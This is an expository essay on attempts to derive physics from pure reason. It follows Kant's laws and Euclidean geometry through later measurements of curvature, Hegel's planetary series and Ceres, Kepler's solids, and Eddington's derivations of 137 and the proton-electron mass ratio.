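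Some evidence already counted against the inverse-cube law. The pressure of air roughly doubles when its volume is halved, and Newton had shown that if this happens because air particles repel their neighbours, the force between them must fall as 1/r. Kant replied that the springiness of air comes from heat and not from the basic repulsion of matter. He was right about the heat, but in replying this way he set aside the best measurement available for testing his law. He added that he did not want readers to treat the law of repulsion as essential to his theory. Physicists now explain the resistance of solid bodies by electric forces and the quantum behaviour of electrons, without any universal inverse-cube repulsion.

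The argument about attraction reached a much better result, but it assumes that the force spreads without loss and that Euclid's geometry is true. In a space curved like the surface of a sphere, with radius of curvature R, a sphere of radius r has area 4πR² sin²(r/R). At r = R/2 this is about 8 per cent less than Euclid's 4πr², so a force that spread as Kant described would be about 9 per cent stronger there than the inverse-square law predicts.

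It is uncertain how much Kant meant to claim. He offered the derivation as a "small preliminary remark" for anyone who might attempt the full construction, and said that metaphysics would not be to blame if the attempt failed. Later in the same chapter he wrote that physicists must learn the laws of gravity from experience. *Space, Pure Intuition, and Laws in the Metaphysical Foundations* tries to reconcile these passages. The paper argues that, for Kant, geometry explains why the attraction follows an inverse-square law, given that matter attracts and that the attraction spreads evenly. It also argues that Kant used general features of space to explain the even spreading.

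### Whether Kant meant to deduce Newton's physics

Kant's three laws of mechanics don't include Newton's second law, that a force equals mass times the acceleration it produces. Without it, someone who accepted Kant's laws and the inverse-square law still couldn't calculate orbits or work out how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth.

Scholars used to read Kant's laws as Newton's laws with proofs added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Watkins challenged this reading in the late 1990s by showing how much Kant's wording and arguments draw on the tradition of Leibniz, and Marius Stan later supported him.

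The philosopher Michael Friedman gives Newton a larger role. Kant denied that anyone could observe absolute space, so he needed another way to tell which bodies are really moving. On Friedman's reading, Kant measured motion from the centre of mass of the solar system. To find that point, astronomers must know the masses of the Sun and planets, which they infer from the accelerations these bodies cause. This inference assumes that all bodies attract each other. Friedman concludes that Kant had to count universal gravitation as a priori, because astronomers need it before they can have any objective experience of motion. In 1992 Friedman held that Newton's three laws define true motion for Kant, but by 2013 he agreed that Kant's own laws do.

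Kant probably aimed to secure only the framework within which physicists look for particular laws, not to deduce all of Newtonian physics, since he remarked that we learn the laws of gravity from experience. But he claimed certainty for Euclid's geometry and for his own three laws of mechanics, and later physicists could test both.

### Geometries other than Euclid's

One of Euclid's axioms implies that through a point outside a straight line there is exactly one parallel to it. Mathematicians had tried for two thousand years to prove this from the other axioms. Around 1830 the Hungarian János Bolyai and the Russian Nikolai Lobachevsky independently assumed that there are many parallels, and developed an extensive geometry where others had expected a contradiction. In this hyperbolic geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the shortfall grows with the triangle's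 area.

Kragh (2012), in *Geometry and Astronomy*, describes how Carl Friedrich Gauss had reached similar ideas earlier without publishing them. In 1817 Gauss told the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers that geometry should be classed with mechanics and not with arithmetic, which he still considered purely a priori. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann treated curvature as a possible property of space itself, and his work led to the standard list of three uniform geometries, which are flat (as Euclid assumed), hyperbolic and spherical. In a spherical space, the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Such a space has a finite volume but no edge, just as the Earth's surface has a finite area but no edge.

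In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to represent hyperbolic geometry inside Euclid's, so that any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclid's. This alone does not refute Kant, because he held that Euclid's axioms are synthetic, which implies that people can deny them without contradicting themselves. A Kantian could add that we can reason about curved space but never perceive or picture it. Hermann von Helmholtz answered this in 1870 by describing what an observer in a curved space would see. If he was right, our form of perception does not force Euclid's geometry on us, and only measurement can show which geometry is true.

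### Measuring the curvature of space

In a space with radius of curvature R, the sum of a triangle's angles differs from 180 degrees by the triangle's area divided by R², in radians. Gauss surveyed a triangle between three German mountains, with sides of about 69, 85 and 107 kilometres and an area of roughly 2,900 square kilometres. For its angle sum to be off by even one second of arc (1/3,600 of a degree), R would have to be as small as about 25,000 kilometres, or twice the Earth's diameter. Kragh reports that most historians now reject the popular story that Gauss was testing Euclid's geometry. Gauss knew that a real test would need distances as large as those to the stars.

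In 1829 Lobachevsky used the star Sirius to test whether space is flat. From its parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun, he calculated that the angles of the triangle formed by the Sun, the Earth and Sirius add up to 180 degrees to within 0.00000372 seconds of arc. His parallax for Sirius was more than three times too large, but he drew the lasting conclusion that measurements could prove space to be curved but never exactly flat, because the curvature might be too small to detect.

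In *On the Permissible Numerical Value of the Curvature of Space* (1900), the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild pointed out a flaw in the usual argument from such triangles. Astronomers cannot measure the angle at the star, so they calculate it from the other two by assuming Euclid's geometry. Schwarzschild therefore worked out what parallaxes would look like in curved space. In a hyperbolic space, even the most distant star would have a parallax of at least r/R, where r is the radius of the Earth's orbit and R is the radius of curvature of the space. Astronomers knew many stars with parallaxes below 0.05 seconds, so R had to be more than 4 million times r, or about 63 light years.

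Parallaxes set no such limit for a space with positive curvature, so Schwarzschild considered how crowded the stars would be. If R were only 30,000 Earth–Sun distances, the hundred or so nearest stars would be spread through nearly all of space. The other 100 million would be packed into the rest, about 40 Earth–Sun distances apart, roughly as far as Pluto is from the Sun, and would visibly disturb each other. He concluded that R could be about 100 million Earth–Sun distances, or 1,600 light years, but not much less.

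In general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, matter curves both space and time. The theory predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc. About half of this comes from the curvature of space, so a similar theory with flat space would give only 0.87. British astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and their results favoured the larger figure. Measurements of radio signals passing near the Sun to and from the Cassini spacecraft have since confirmed the spatial part to within a few parts in 100,000. Euclid's geometry is therefore slightly wrong near the Sun.

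Cosmologists now ask whether space is also curved on the largest scales. The parameter Ω_K is zero for flat space, positive for hyperbolic space and negative for spherical space. The radius of curvature is c/(H₀√|Ω_K|), where H₀ is the present rate of cosmic expansion. *DESI DR2 Results IV (2026)* combines a survey of galaxies and quasars with measurements of radiation left over from the early universe, and obtains Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. This is about two standard errors from zero, so compatible with flat space. The central value would mean a hyperbolic space with a radius of curvature of about 310 billion light years. Even at the upper end of the likely range for Ω_K, the radius would be more than 200 billion light years, about three billion times Schwarzschild's limit for hyperbolic space.

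The sign of the curvature, if there is any, is still unclear. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies (2026)* reports that most measurements fit a flat universe, but some analyses of data from the Planck satellite alone favoured a spherical one at more than three standard errors. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe (2026)* notes that more recent data mildly favour the opposite curvature. The average curvature is close to zero, which agrees with Kant's belief that space is Euclidean, but cosmologists had to measure it to find out, whereas Kant thought the geometry of space could be known without measurement.

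### Conservation of matter in nuclear reactions

Kant's first law seemed true for longer, because chemical reactions hardly change mass. When hydrogen burns to form water, the energy released carries away only about two parts in ten billion of the mass, far too little for a chemist's balance to detect.

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium in Cambridge and split it into helium. A lithium atom has a mass of 7.0160 atomic mass units and a hydrogen atom 1.0078, for a total of 8.0238. The two helium atoms have a combined mass of 8.0052, which is 0.0186 units, or 0.23 per cent, less. By Einstein's equation E = mc², the missing mass is equivalent to 17.3 million electronvolts of energy. Cockcroft and Walton found that the helium nuclei flew apart with a combined energy of about 17.2 million electronvolts.

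Kant identified the quantity of matter with the number of its parts, and he measured it by how much motion a body has at a given speed, which amounts to measuring its mass. The lithium reaction is a problem for his proof because the mass falls while the number of parts stays the same, at four protons, four neutrons and four electrons. In other reactions the parts themselves disappear. For example, an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, can annihilate each other and leave only gamma rays.

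Kant's proof was about movable parts of matter and does not mention energy, so it is hard to rescue the law by reading it as the conservation of energy, which does hold in these reactions. Descartes had the same trouble identifying the quantity that God conserves. Kant's other two laws have held up better. Inertia is still part of physics, and the equality of action and reaction survives as the conservation of momentum, as long as physicists include the momentum carried by light and other fields.

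### Geometry as a convention

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré offered a different defence of Euclid in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He imagined people living inside a large ball that is hot at the centre and cools to absolute zero at its surface. Everything in it shrinks as it cools, so a ruler carried halfway to the surface has three quarters of its length at the centre. The inhabitants don't notice because they shrink too. Their steps get shorter as they walk outwards, and they never reach the surface. If light also bends in a suitable way, they will conclude from their measurements that they live in an infinite hyperbolic space, although an outsider would say that they live in a finite Euclidean ball with an odd distribution of heat.

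Poincaré concluded that experiments can test geometry only together with assumptions about rulers and light, and that we can always keep the geometry by changing the assumptions. Schwarzschild, for example, favoured a closed space, in which light from the far side of the Sun should travel all the way around and form a second image of the Sun in the opposite part of the sky. Nobody had seen this second image, but he kept the closed space by supposing that dust or something similar dims the light by 40 magnitudes, a factor of 10¹⁶.

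Poincaré's view, called conventionalism, keeps Kant's claim that experience cannot refute Euclid. But it gives up the claim that Euclid's geometry is a truth about everything we perceive, and treats it as a choice of description, like the choice between metres and feet. Poincaré expected physicists always to choose Euclid's geometry because it is the simplest. Einstein instead accepted a more complicated geometry because it made the physics as a whole simpler. One can still describe his theory as flat space in which gravity distorts all rulers and clocks alike, and the predictions will be the same. But physicists have to learn the size of those distortions from observation, so the freedom to choose a geometry doesn't help anyone derive physics from reason alone.

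### A priori principles that can change

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to save more of Kant in 1920. Benedictus and Dieks (2013), in *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability*, explain that he saw two conflicts between Kant and relativity, one over Euclid's geometry and the other over time. Kant's absolute time implied that two distant events are simultaneous either for everyone or for no one, but in special relativity observers moving relative to each other can disagree.

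Reichenbach's solution was to separate two things that Kant had meant by "a priori". He gave up the idea that a priori principles are necessary and hold for ever, but kept the idea that they are constitutive, meaning that they help to define the objects a theory is about. Before a physicist can test a law about lengths, for instance, a rule has to settle what counts as a length in the world. *Reichenbach's Concept of Logical Analysis of Science* says he called such rules principles of coordination and distinguished them from ordinary empirical laws, which connect quantities that are already well defined.

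If we need a principle to measure anything at all, it is hard to see how measurements could ever show that it is wrong. Reichenbach answered that measurements are never exact, so the same results can support both an old principle and a slightly different new one. For example, if two events a kilometre apart along a railway track are simultaneous for an observer on the platform, they are about a third of a trillionth of a second apart for an observer on a train moving at 30 metres per second. Physicists can therefore use Newton's notion of time to build the instruments whose measurements eventually lead them to replace it.

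Moritz Schlick, a leading figure among the philosophers later known as logical positivists, was not persuaded. He wrote to Reichenbach that principles which can change are not a priori in Kant's sense and are better called conventions. Benedictus and Dieks recount that Reichenbach gave in and dropped the Kantian vocabulary. *The Relative Necessity of the Kantian A Priori* treats how to distinguish Reichenbach's earlier position from Schlick's as a still open problem. A defender of Reichenbach can say that conventions are free choices, while physicists who revise a coordinating principle have to keep the old one as an approximation.

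Friedman later revived the idea as the relativized a priori. In *Einstein, Kant, and the relativized a priori*, Friedman (2009) argues that Einstein's creation of both theories of relativity fits Reichenbach's account, and that Kant's ideas contributed to their creation through Helmholtz, Ernst Mach and Poincaré. His main example is the principle of equivalence, which identifies the effects of gravity with those of inertia. In general relativity, freely falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime. Friedman holds that the curvature would have no empirical meaning without the principle of equivalence, which links these paths to falling bodies.

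Friedman keeps Kant's idea that some principles must be in place before a theory can be tested, but gives up the hope that reason alone can discover them once and for all. Physicists had good reason to adopt the principle of equivalence because experiments had shown that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate. Even if the principle is a priori within general relativity, someone who had never seen anything fall could not have known to start from it.

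*Kant, Schlick and Friedman on Space, Time and Gravity (2018)* argues that the principle is unnecessary even in close relatives of the theory. In "massive gravity", a family of theories that physicists began to develop in 1939, the particle that carries gravity has a tiny mass. These theories keep a flat background geometry, so gravity and inertia remain distinct, but they still make testable predictions. *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics (2019)* concludes that such a theory's empirical content lies in its field equations, not in any principle about geometry.

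The 2019 work also uses massive gravity to defend Kant. Schlick had argued around 1920 that general relativity leaves the synthetic a priori either false or empty. The 2019 work argues that Kant's view remained viable because massive gravity retains a flat geometry. In 1972 physicists found what looked like a fatal instability in these theories, but the work argues that Kant's view may be viable again today. This defense preserves little of Kant's view, because rulers and light rays in massive gravity do not follow the flat geometry, so that geometry is no longer the form of anything we perceive. Whether gravity's carrier has any mass is also a question for experiment.

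## Hegel's planetary distances and the discovery of Ceres

In 1801 the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel ended a dissertation on the planets' orbits with a number series for their distances from the Sun. The series left no place for a planet between Mars and Jupiter, but the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi had found Ceres there on 1 January of that year.

The story became a favourite joke about philosophers who meddle in physics, and it changed as people retold it. In *Broca's Brain*, Sagan says Hegel declared in 1799 or 1800 that the solar system could contain no new objects. Hegel claimed much less, and he wrote after Piazzi had discovered Ceres.

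### The argument against Newton

Most of the dissertation is about forces. In *Planet Orbits*, David Healan's 2006 translation, Hegel mainly complains that Newton mistook lines in a diagram for forces in nature. A mathematician can split each small piece of a planet's curved path into a movement along the tangent and a movement towards the Sun. Hegel accepted this as a useful device but denied that a separate force corresponds to each line.

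Newton's theory needs only one force, because a planet continues along the tangent by inertia. Hegel thought a second, "centrifugal" force caused the tangential motion, a common confusion at the time. His criticism of Newton's proof of Kepler's second law was better. *Hegel's Hat Trick* (Burbidge 1999) cites two scholars who consider it well founded.

Hegel's treatment of experiments was worse. Pendulum clocks run slow near the equator, and Newton's followers explained that gravity is effectively weaker there, partly because the Earth rotates. Hegel replied that the bob could equally be heavier at the equator and so cling more firmly to the vertical. But a pendulum of length L has a period of 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so stronger gravity would make the clock run faster.

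Newton had also tested whether bodies of equal weight resist acceleration equally. He put equal weights of gold, silver, sand and other materials in identical boxes, hung them as pendulums and compared their swings. If gold had more inertia than sand of the same weight, the gold pendulum would swing more slowly. The two swing at the same rate, and Einstein later relied on this fact for his principle of equivalence. Hegel missed this purpose and mocked Newton for making the weights equal and then discovering that they were equal.

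Hegel also offered his own derivations of physical laws. He argued that a line becomes a square when it takes on form in space, and that this is why the distance a body falls grows as the square of the time. For a planet, he combined the line of its distance with the square of its motion into a "cube" that he said was the same for all planets. If he meant distance times the square of the speed, he was right, and the claim is equivalent to Kepler's third law. But his argument gives no reason to square the motion rather than the distance, and he already knew Kepler's law.

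### Plato's numbers

On the last pages, Hegel conceded that the planets' distances seem to be a matter of experience alone, but held that they could not be "alien to reason".

Astronomers already had a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. MacTutor's *The Missing Planet* traces it to a footnote that Johann Daniel Titius added to a book he translated in 1766, which the astronomer Johann Elert Bode copied in 1772. In units of the Earth's distance, the Titius-Bode rule is 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and 2 for Mars. Mercury is an exception and is assigned 0.4, although n = −1 would give 0.55. For n = 3 the rule gives 2.8, where nobody had seen a planet. Titius and Bode both thought that the Creator would not have left the space empty. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was found to be 19.2, close to the 19.6 the rule gives for n = 6.

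Hegel considered this rule of no interest to philosophy because it does not generate its numbers by powers. He preferred a series from Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue in which a divine craftsman builds the universe according to numerical proportions. Plato combined the powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8) with the powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27) to get 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 8, 27. Hegel replaced the 8 with 16, then raised each number to the fourth power and took the cube root. For Jupiter, 9⁴ is 6,561, whose cube root is about 18.7. He made one more exception and replaced the first result, 1, with the cube root of 3.

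| Body | Number in series | Hegel's printed distance | Hegel, Earth = 1 | Titius-Bode | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 2 | 2.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 3 | 4.37 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 4 | 6.34 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | none | none | none | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 9 | 18.75 | 4.29 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 16 | 40.34 | 9.23 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
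| Uranus | 27 | 81 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | none | none | none | 38.8 | 30.1 |

If the Earth's distance is set to 1, Hegel's figures for Mercury, Venus and Jupiter are 17 to 19 per cent too small. Choosing the scale to fit all seven planets reduces the largest error to about 10 per cent, though Neuser, who translated the dissertation into German in 1986, gives 8.3 per cent. The Titius-Bode rule is accurate to within about 5 per cent for every body in the table except Neptune.

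Hegel gave no reason for his changes, but they made the series fit the planets better. Plato's 8 would have put Saturn closer to the Sun than Jupiter, and the original first term would have put Mercury at 0.23 instead of 0.32. Plato's series had also looked complete because its last number, 27, is the sum of the other six. Replacing 8 with 16 destroyed this property, since the six numbers then add up to 35.

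Hegel needed another series for Saturn's moons. He noted that the periods of the inner four are in the ratio of the square roots of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is correct to within about 3 per cent. Newton's theory explains part of this pattern. Gravitational attraction between the first and third of these moons keeps one period at twice the other, and the same is true of the second and fourth.

### How astronomers found Ceres, lost it and found it again

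The German astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach believed in the Titius-Bode rule so firmly that by 1785 he had calculated an orbit for the missing planet. In September 1800 he and several colleagues founded a society to search for it. They listed Piazzi as a member, but he had not heard of the plan when he found Ceres from Palermo while measuring stars for a catalogue.

Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli, in *Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*, reconstruct what followed. Piazzi tracked the object until 11 February, across only about 3 degrees of sky. It then disappeared into the Sun's glare. He called it a comet in his letter to Bode, but told a friend it might be "something better than a comet". Bode received the letter on 20 March. He assumed the distance the rule predicted, found that a circular orbit at that distance fitted the observations, and announced a new planet to newspapers in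 Hamburg, Jena and Berlin.

By the end of June most astronomers agreed with him. In August they looked for Ceres where the best available orbit put it and found nothing, and some began to doubt that it existed.

On 27 August 1801, his thirty-first birthday, Hegel defended twelve theses at the University of Jena. *Hegel's Theses 1801* includes the claims that contradiction is the rule of the true and that the square is the law of nature, but nothing about the number or spacing of the planets. He had not finished his dissertation, the *Dissertatio philosophica de orbitis planetarum*, in time for the defence. According to Martin Walter's introduction to the 2022 edition, he submitted it on 18 October, the day before his lectures were due to start.

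Meanwhile, Zach's journal had published Piazzi's complete observations in September. Carl Friedrich Gauss, then 24, calculated an orbit from them in little more than a month. Unlike Bode, he did not assume a distance in advance. Merz (1906) reports that Gauss's orbit put Ceres 6 or 7 degrees further east than the other predictions. Zach saw Ceres near the place Gauss had predicted on 7 December, and confirmed on 31 December that it had moved.

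The Titius-Bode rule helped Bode recognise what Piazzi had found, but Piazzi had not used it, and Gauss calculated the orbit from the observations. In March 1802 Wilhelm Olbers discovered a second body, Pallas, at about the same distance as Ceres, although the rule predicts only one planet there. For Neptune, discovered in 1846, the rule predicts a distance of 38.8 astronomical units from the Sun, which is 29 per cent larger than the actual distance of 30.1.

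Neither Hegel's series nor the Titius-Bode rule has an accepted mechanism. Planets that are too close together disturb each other's orbits, which may help to explain why the gaps tend to widen outwards, but this doesn't account for the Titius-Bode rule's constants, 0.4 and 0.3, or its doubling at each step.

### What Hegel claimed and what he could have known

Karl Popper used the case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* to portray Hegel as a fraud. Burbidge quotes Popper's jibe that Hegel's method could "draw real physical rabbits out of purely metaphysical hats". In a still more famous story, Hegel replies that if the facts disagree with the theory, so much the worse for the facts. Walter thinks that Clémence Royer first attributed this reply to Hegel, in her preface to an 1866 French edition of Darwin.

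In the dissertation, Hegel wrote that if Plato's series gives the true order of nature, then there is a large space between the fourth and fifth places and no planet is missing there. Neuser points out that Hegel left open whether the series is true, and concludes that nobody can show from the Latin text that Hegel denied the existence of Ceres. Popper's charge that Hegel offered an a priori proof is therefore wrong.

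Some defenders go further and treat the series as a parody. Neuser considers this possible, since the astronomical literature of the 1790s was full of attempts to fit distances to number series. The historian William Ashworth argues more confidently, in Linda Hall Library's *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel* (2019), that Hegel set a second arbitrary series beside the first to show that such series predict nothing.

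Reading the series as a joke is probably too generous to Hegel. His introduction promises to demonstrate "the real strength of philosophy" in determining quantities through a famous ancient example, which is the *Timaeus* series. He then went on to the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, which he would have had little reason to do if he were joking. *Plato, Kepler, and Newton as Cosmologists* also takes the reference to Plato seriously, but as a point about the logic suited to empirical science, not as a theory of the solar system.

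*Frequently Asked Questions*, on hegel.net, defends Hegel by arguing that he cannot have been deducing the planetary distances from concepts, because he was looking for a series that fitted the measured distances better than the existing one. This is a good answer to Popper, but it means that Hegel fitted his series to distances already known, and did so poorly, since the rule he rejected fits them better.

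Hegel could easily have known of the reported discovery of Ceres. Walter reports that Jena's own *Allgemeine Literatur-Zeitung* carried the news that spring, and Cunningham, Marsden and Orchiston (2009), in *How the First Dwarf Planet Became the Asteroid Ceres*, describe German astronomers quarrelling over the planet's name from May onwards. Yet Hegel wrote only that people were eagerly looking for a planet in the gap. He could not have known that the report was correct, because nobody had seen Ceres for eight months when he handed in his dissertation. He was at fault for leaving out a reported discovery that bore directly on his series, but he did not deny an established fact.

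Hegel later gave up the series, but not the aim of finding a law for the planets' distances. Neuser quotes the first edition of Hegel's *Encyclopaedia*, from 1817, where he wrote that what he had said in the dissertation no longer satisfied him. In his lectures on nature, Hegel said that nobody had yet found such a law, and complained that astronomers despised a question he considered necessary.

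### Kepler's nested solids

Johannes Kepler had wanted such a law two centuries earlier. MacTutor quotes his account of trying simple ratios between the distances, which he gave up because none agreed with Copernicus's figures. He then tried adding an invisible planet between Jupiter and Mars, but the gap was still too large.

In the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596, Kepler turned to geometry. He knew of six planets, and there are exactly five regular solids, whose faces are all identical regular polygons. He imagined each planet's orbit within a spherical shell and fitted one solid into each of the five gaps between the shells, with a cube between Saturn and Jupiter and a tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars. This would explain both the number of planets and their distances.

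The sphere around a tetrahedron is exactly three times as wide as the sphere that fits inside it. By modern measurements, Jupiter's smallest distance from the Sun is 2.97 times Mars's largest, close to the tetrahedron's ratio. A cube gives a ratio of 1.73, but Saturn's smallest distance is 1.65 times Jupiter's largest.

Kepler checked these ratios against Copernicus's distances, and the mismatches were one reason he wanted the more accurate observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Tycho's data on Mars led Kepler to discover that planets move in ellipses. He never abandoned the solids, but by 1619 he accepted that they could not determine the distances on their own. It can be proved a priori that there are only five regular solids, but Kepler had no such proof that the planets' orbits follow them. The discovery of a seventh planet in 1781 refuted his explanation of why there were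 six.

### Why an arrangement is the worst target

Even a complete set of physical laws would not have let Hegel or Kepler derive the planets' distances, because Newton's law of gravity allows a planet to orbit at any distance. The seven planets of the star TRAPPIST-1 obey the same laws as ours, but all of them orbit much closer to their star than Mercury does to the Sun. To calculate the distances in either system, a theorist would also need to know how the original gas and dust were distributed and which bodies happened to collide, and no one can derive those facts from pure reason.

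Mistakes about an arrangement are also harder to catch. A proposed law of motion applies to every stone and every planet, so people soon find a counterexample to a false one. Hegel's series had to match only seven distances, all of which he knew in advance. A formula with a few adjustable parts can often do that by chance, so only the discovery of another planet could test the series.

The number of planets depends partly on how people define a planet. Astronomers at first accepted Ceres as a planet, Herschel proposed in 1802 to call it and Pallas asteroids, and in 2006 the International Astronomical Union classed Ceres as a dwarf planet. A successful derivation would therefore have had to produce different numbers of planets at different times, even though Ceres's orbit hardly changed.

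## Eddington's derivation of the constants of nature

Arthur Eddington (1882–1944) understood physics better than Hegel, who was confused about pendulums, so a poor grasp of the subject can't explain Eddington's failure. McCrea and Temple's 1945 obituary, *Arthur Stanley Eddington*, ranked him first among the creators of theoretical astrophysics. From 1929 until his death, he tried to deduce the dimensionless constants of physics. These looked like better targets than planetary distances, which vary from one star to the next.

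He had not always thought this possible. Kragh notes that in 1920 Eddington attributed the laws of mechanics and gravitation to the mind, but thought that the laws physicists had not yet explained belonged to the external world. In 1923 he still thought that the number of particles in the world was "presumably decided by pure accident". He changed his mind after 1928, when Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that combined quantum theory with special relativity.

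### The fishing net

Eddington explained his view with a story, which MacTutor quotes. A zoologist studies ocean life with a net and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that small creatures slip through the net. The zoologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish".

The rule about size comes from the net, so anyone who had examined the mesh could have stated it before the first catch, and no catch will ever break it. Eddington thought that all the fundamental laws of physics come from our senses and intellect in the same way. The philosopher Broad explains in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* that experiments could then only check the theorist's work. On this view, if a measurement disagreed with such a law, the theorist must have reasoned badly or misunderstood the experimental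 procedure.

Eddington's best example was relativity. No experiment can settle for every observer whether two distant events are simultaneous, so the laws of physics should be the same whichever answer someone adopts. Eddington held that this requirement and a similar one about motion through the ether (the medium once thought to carry light) lead to the equations of special relativity.

Eddington claimed to deduce four pure numbers: the fine-structure constant, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, the ratio of the electrical to the gravitational force between them, and a ratio comparing the curvature of space with a quantum wavelength. Kant had also argued that the mind shapes what we perceive, but he never tried to derive a number such as 1/137 from that idea.

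Eddington's analogy of a fishing net does not support his claim that our equipment for observing and thinking "by itself" determines the number of particles into which matter appears to be divided. The mesh of a net determines the size of the smallest fish in the catch, but not the number of fish. A net with a fixed number of pockets, each big enough for one fish, would at least set a maximum, but some pockets could be empty. The zoologist would also still have to look at the net to count its pockets.

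### From 136 to 137

Dirac's equation describes the electron with 4 × 4 arrays of numbers. Such an array has 16 entries, so every array of this kind is a combination of 16 basic ones. Eddington's first derivation of the fine-structure constant ran roughly as follows:

1. To describe two particles together, take one of the 16 basic arrays for each. The possible pairs fill a table with 16 rows and 16 columns.
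2. The particles are indistinguishable, so swapping them changes nothing. The entry in row 3, column 7 must therefore equal the entry in row 7, column 3.
3. The 16 entries on the diagonal are independent of each other, and so are half of the other 240. This gives 16 + 120 = 136, or 16 × 17/2.
4. The inverse of the fine-structure constant is this number, 136.

The counting is correct, but it doesn't explain why the number of independent entries in a table should determine how strongly charged particles attract and repel each other. In *Electric charge*, a chapter that tries to see the problem from Eddington's point of view, Kilmister (1995) describes finding this connection as the first part of his task.

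The choice of a symmetric table, which gives 136 independent entries, also needs justification. Without the symmetry requirement, the count would be 256. If each entry had to change sign when the particles are swapped, as quantum theory requires of the wave function of two electrons, it would be 120. Of these three numbers, 136 is the closest to the measured value.

Experiments already gave a value of about 137 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, where Eddington had derived 136. He wrote in 1929 that he could not persuade himself "that the fault lies with the theory", but he soon added 1 and declared that the inverse was exactly 137. According to Kragh, he justified the extra unit by the exclusion principle, the rule that two electrons cannot occupy the same state, which he took to imply that any two elementary particles in the universe are indistinguishable. *How vacuum fluctuations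 determine the properties of the vacuum* (2018) gives another version, in which the electron's orbital motion around the proton adds a degree of freedom, an independent way for the system to vary.

In the sympathetic study *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, Durham (2004) concludes that Eddington, in his last book, ties the extra unit to the energy of electrical attraction and assumes the value 1/137 as a first principle instead of deriving it. The different explanations may be versions of one idea, but Eddington offered them only after measurements had counted against 136. Yet in 1932 he said he had obtained 137 "by pure deduction".

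The current value of the inverse fine-structure constant is 137.035999177, with a standard error of about 0.00000002. Eddington's 137 is within 0.03 per cent of this but differs from it by 1.7 million standard errors. His original 136 differs by about 49 million. Since the fine-structure constant grows with energy, he would also have needed to explain why his count gives the low-energy value.

### The masses of the proton and the electron

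Eddington next proposed that the masses of the proton and the electron are the two solutions of

10m² − 136m + 1 = 0,

where m is measured in units of a "standard mass". McCrea and Temple relate the 136 to rotations in the abstract space of his theory and the 10 to rotations in ordinary spacetime. Ten is also the number of independent entries in a symmetric 4 × 4 table, since 4 × 5/2 = 10.

The solutions are m = (136 ± √18,456)/20, or about 13.593 and 0.007357. Dividing one by the other gives a mass ratio of 1847.6.

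The quadratic equation makes the result look more elaborate than it is. Its two solutions add up to 136/10 and multiply to 1/10. Eddington was therefore assuming that the proton and electron have a total mass of 13.6 standard masses and a reduced mass of 1/136 of a standard mass. (The reduced mass is the product of the two masses divided by their sum, and it governs how the particles move around each other.) The ratio of the total mass to the reduced mass is 136²/10 = 1849.6. For two particles with such unequal masses, the mass ratio is very nearly 2 less than this number. The derivation therefore depends almost entirely on whether there is a good reason to square 136 and divide by 10.

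By then Eddington had replaced 136 with 137 in the fine-structure constant. If he had made the same change when calculating the mass ratio, the result would have been about 1874.9, 2 per cent too large. Instead, he used 136 for mechanical properties and 137 for electrical ones. Durham, who counts many such switches, says that Eddington connected nearly matching results with "a fudge factor (or, in many cases, an entire fudge theory)".

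Eddington's ratio of 1847.6 was impressive when physicists put the measured value at about 1840. But later measurements gave about 1836.5 with an error of 0.5, so his figure was too high by more than 20 times the error. He then argued that the masses in his equation differ from the masses physicists observe. To convert between the two, he multiplied the total mass by 137/136 and the reduced mass by the sixth root of 137/136. The ratio of total to reduced mass therefore had to shrink by a factor of (137/136)^(5/6), or about 1.0061. This lowered it from 1849.6 to 1838.34, and the proton-to-electron mass ratio became 1836.34.

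With an exponent of 4/6 instead of 5/6, the mass ratio would have been 1838.6, and with 6/6 it would have been 1834.1. Eddington gave reasons for choosing 5/6, but they belong to a theory that hardly any other physicist could follow, and he found them when he already knew the measured ratio.

Eddington compared his value for the proton-electron mass ratio, 1836.34, with two values based on experiment, 1836.56 ± 0.51 and 1836.14 ± 0.22. It fell within the margin of error of both. The first value was not fully independent of his theory, because he had used correction factors from the theory to derive it from laboratory data. The modern value is 1836.152673, with a standard error of about 0.00000003. Eddington's value differs from it by 0.19, which is only 0.01 per cent but nearly 6 million times the modern standard error.

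### Counting the protons in the universe

In a 1938 lecture series, Eddington claimed that the universe contains exactly 136 × 2²⁵⁶ protons, or about 1.57 × 10⁷⁹. He believed there were equally many electrons, so the total number of particles, which he called the cosmical number, was 2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶.

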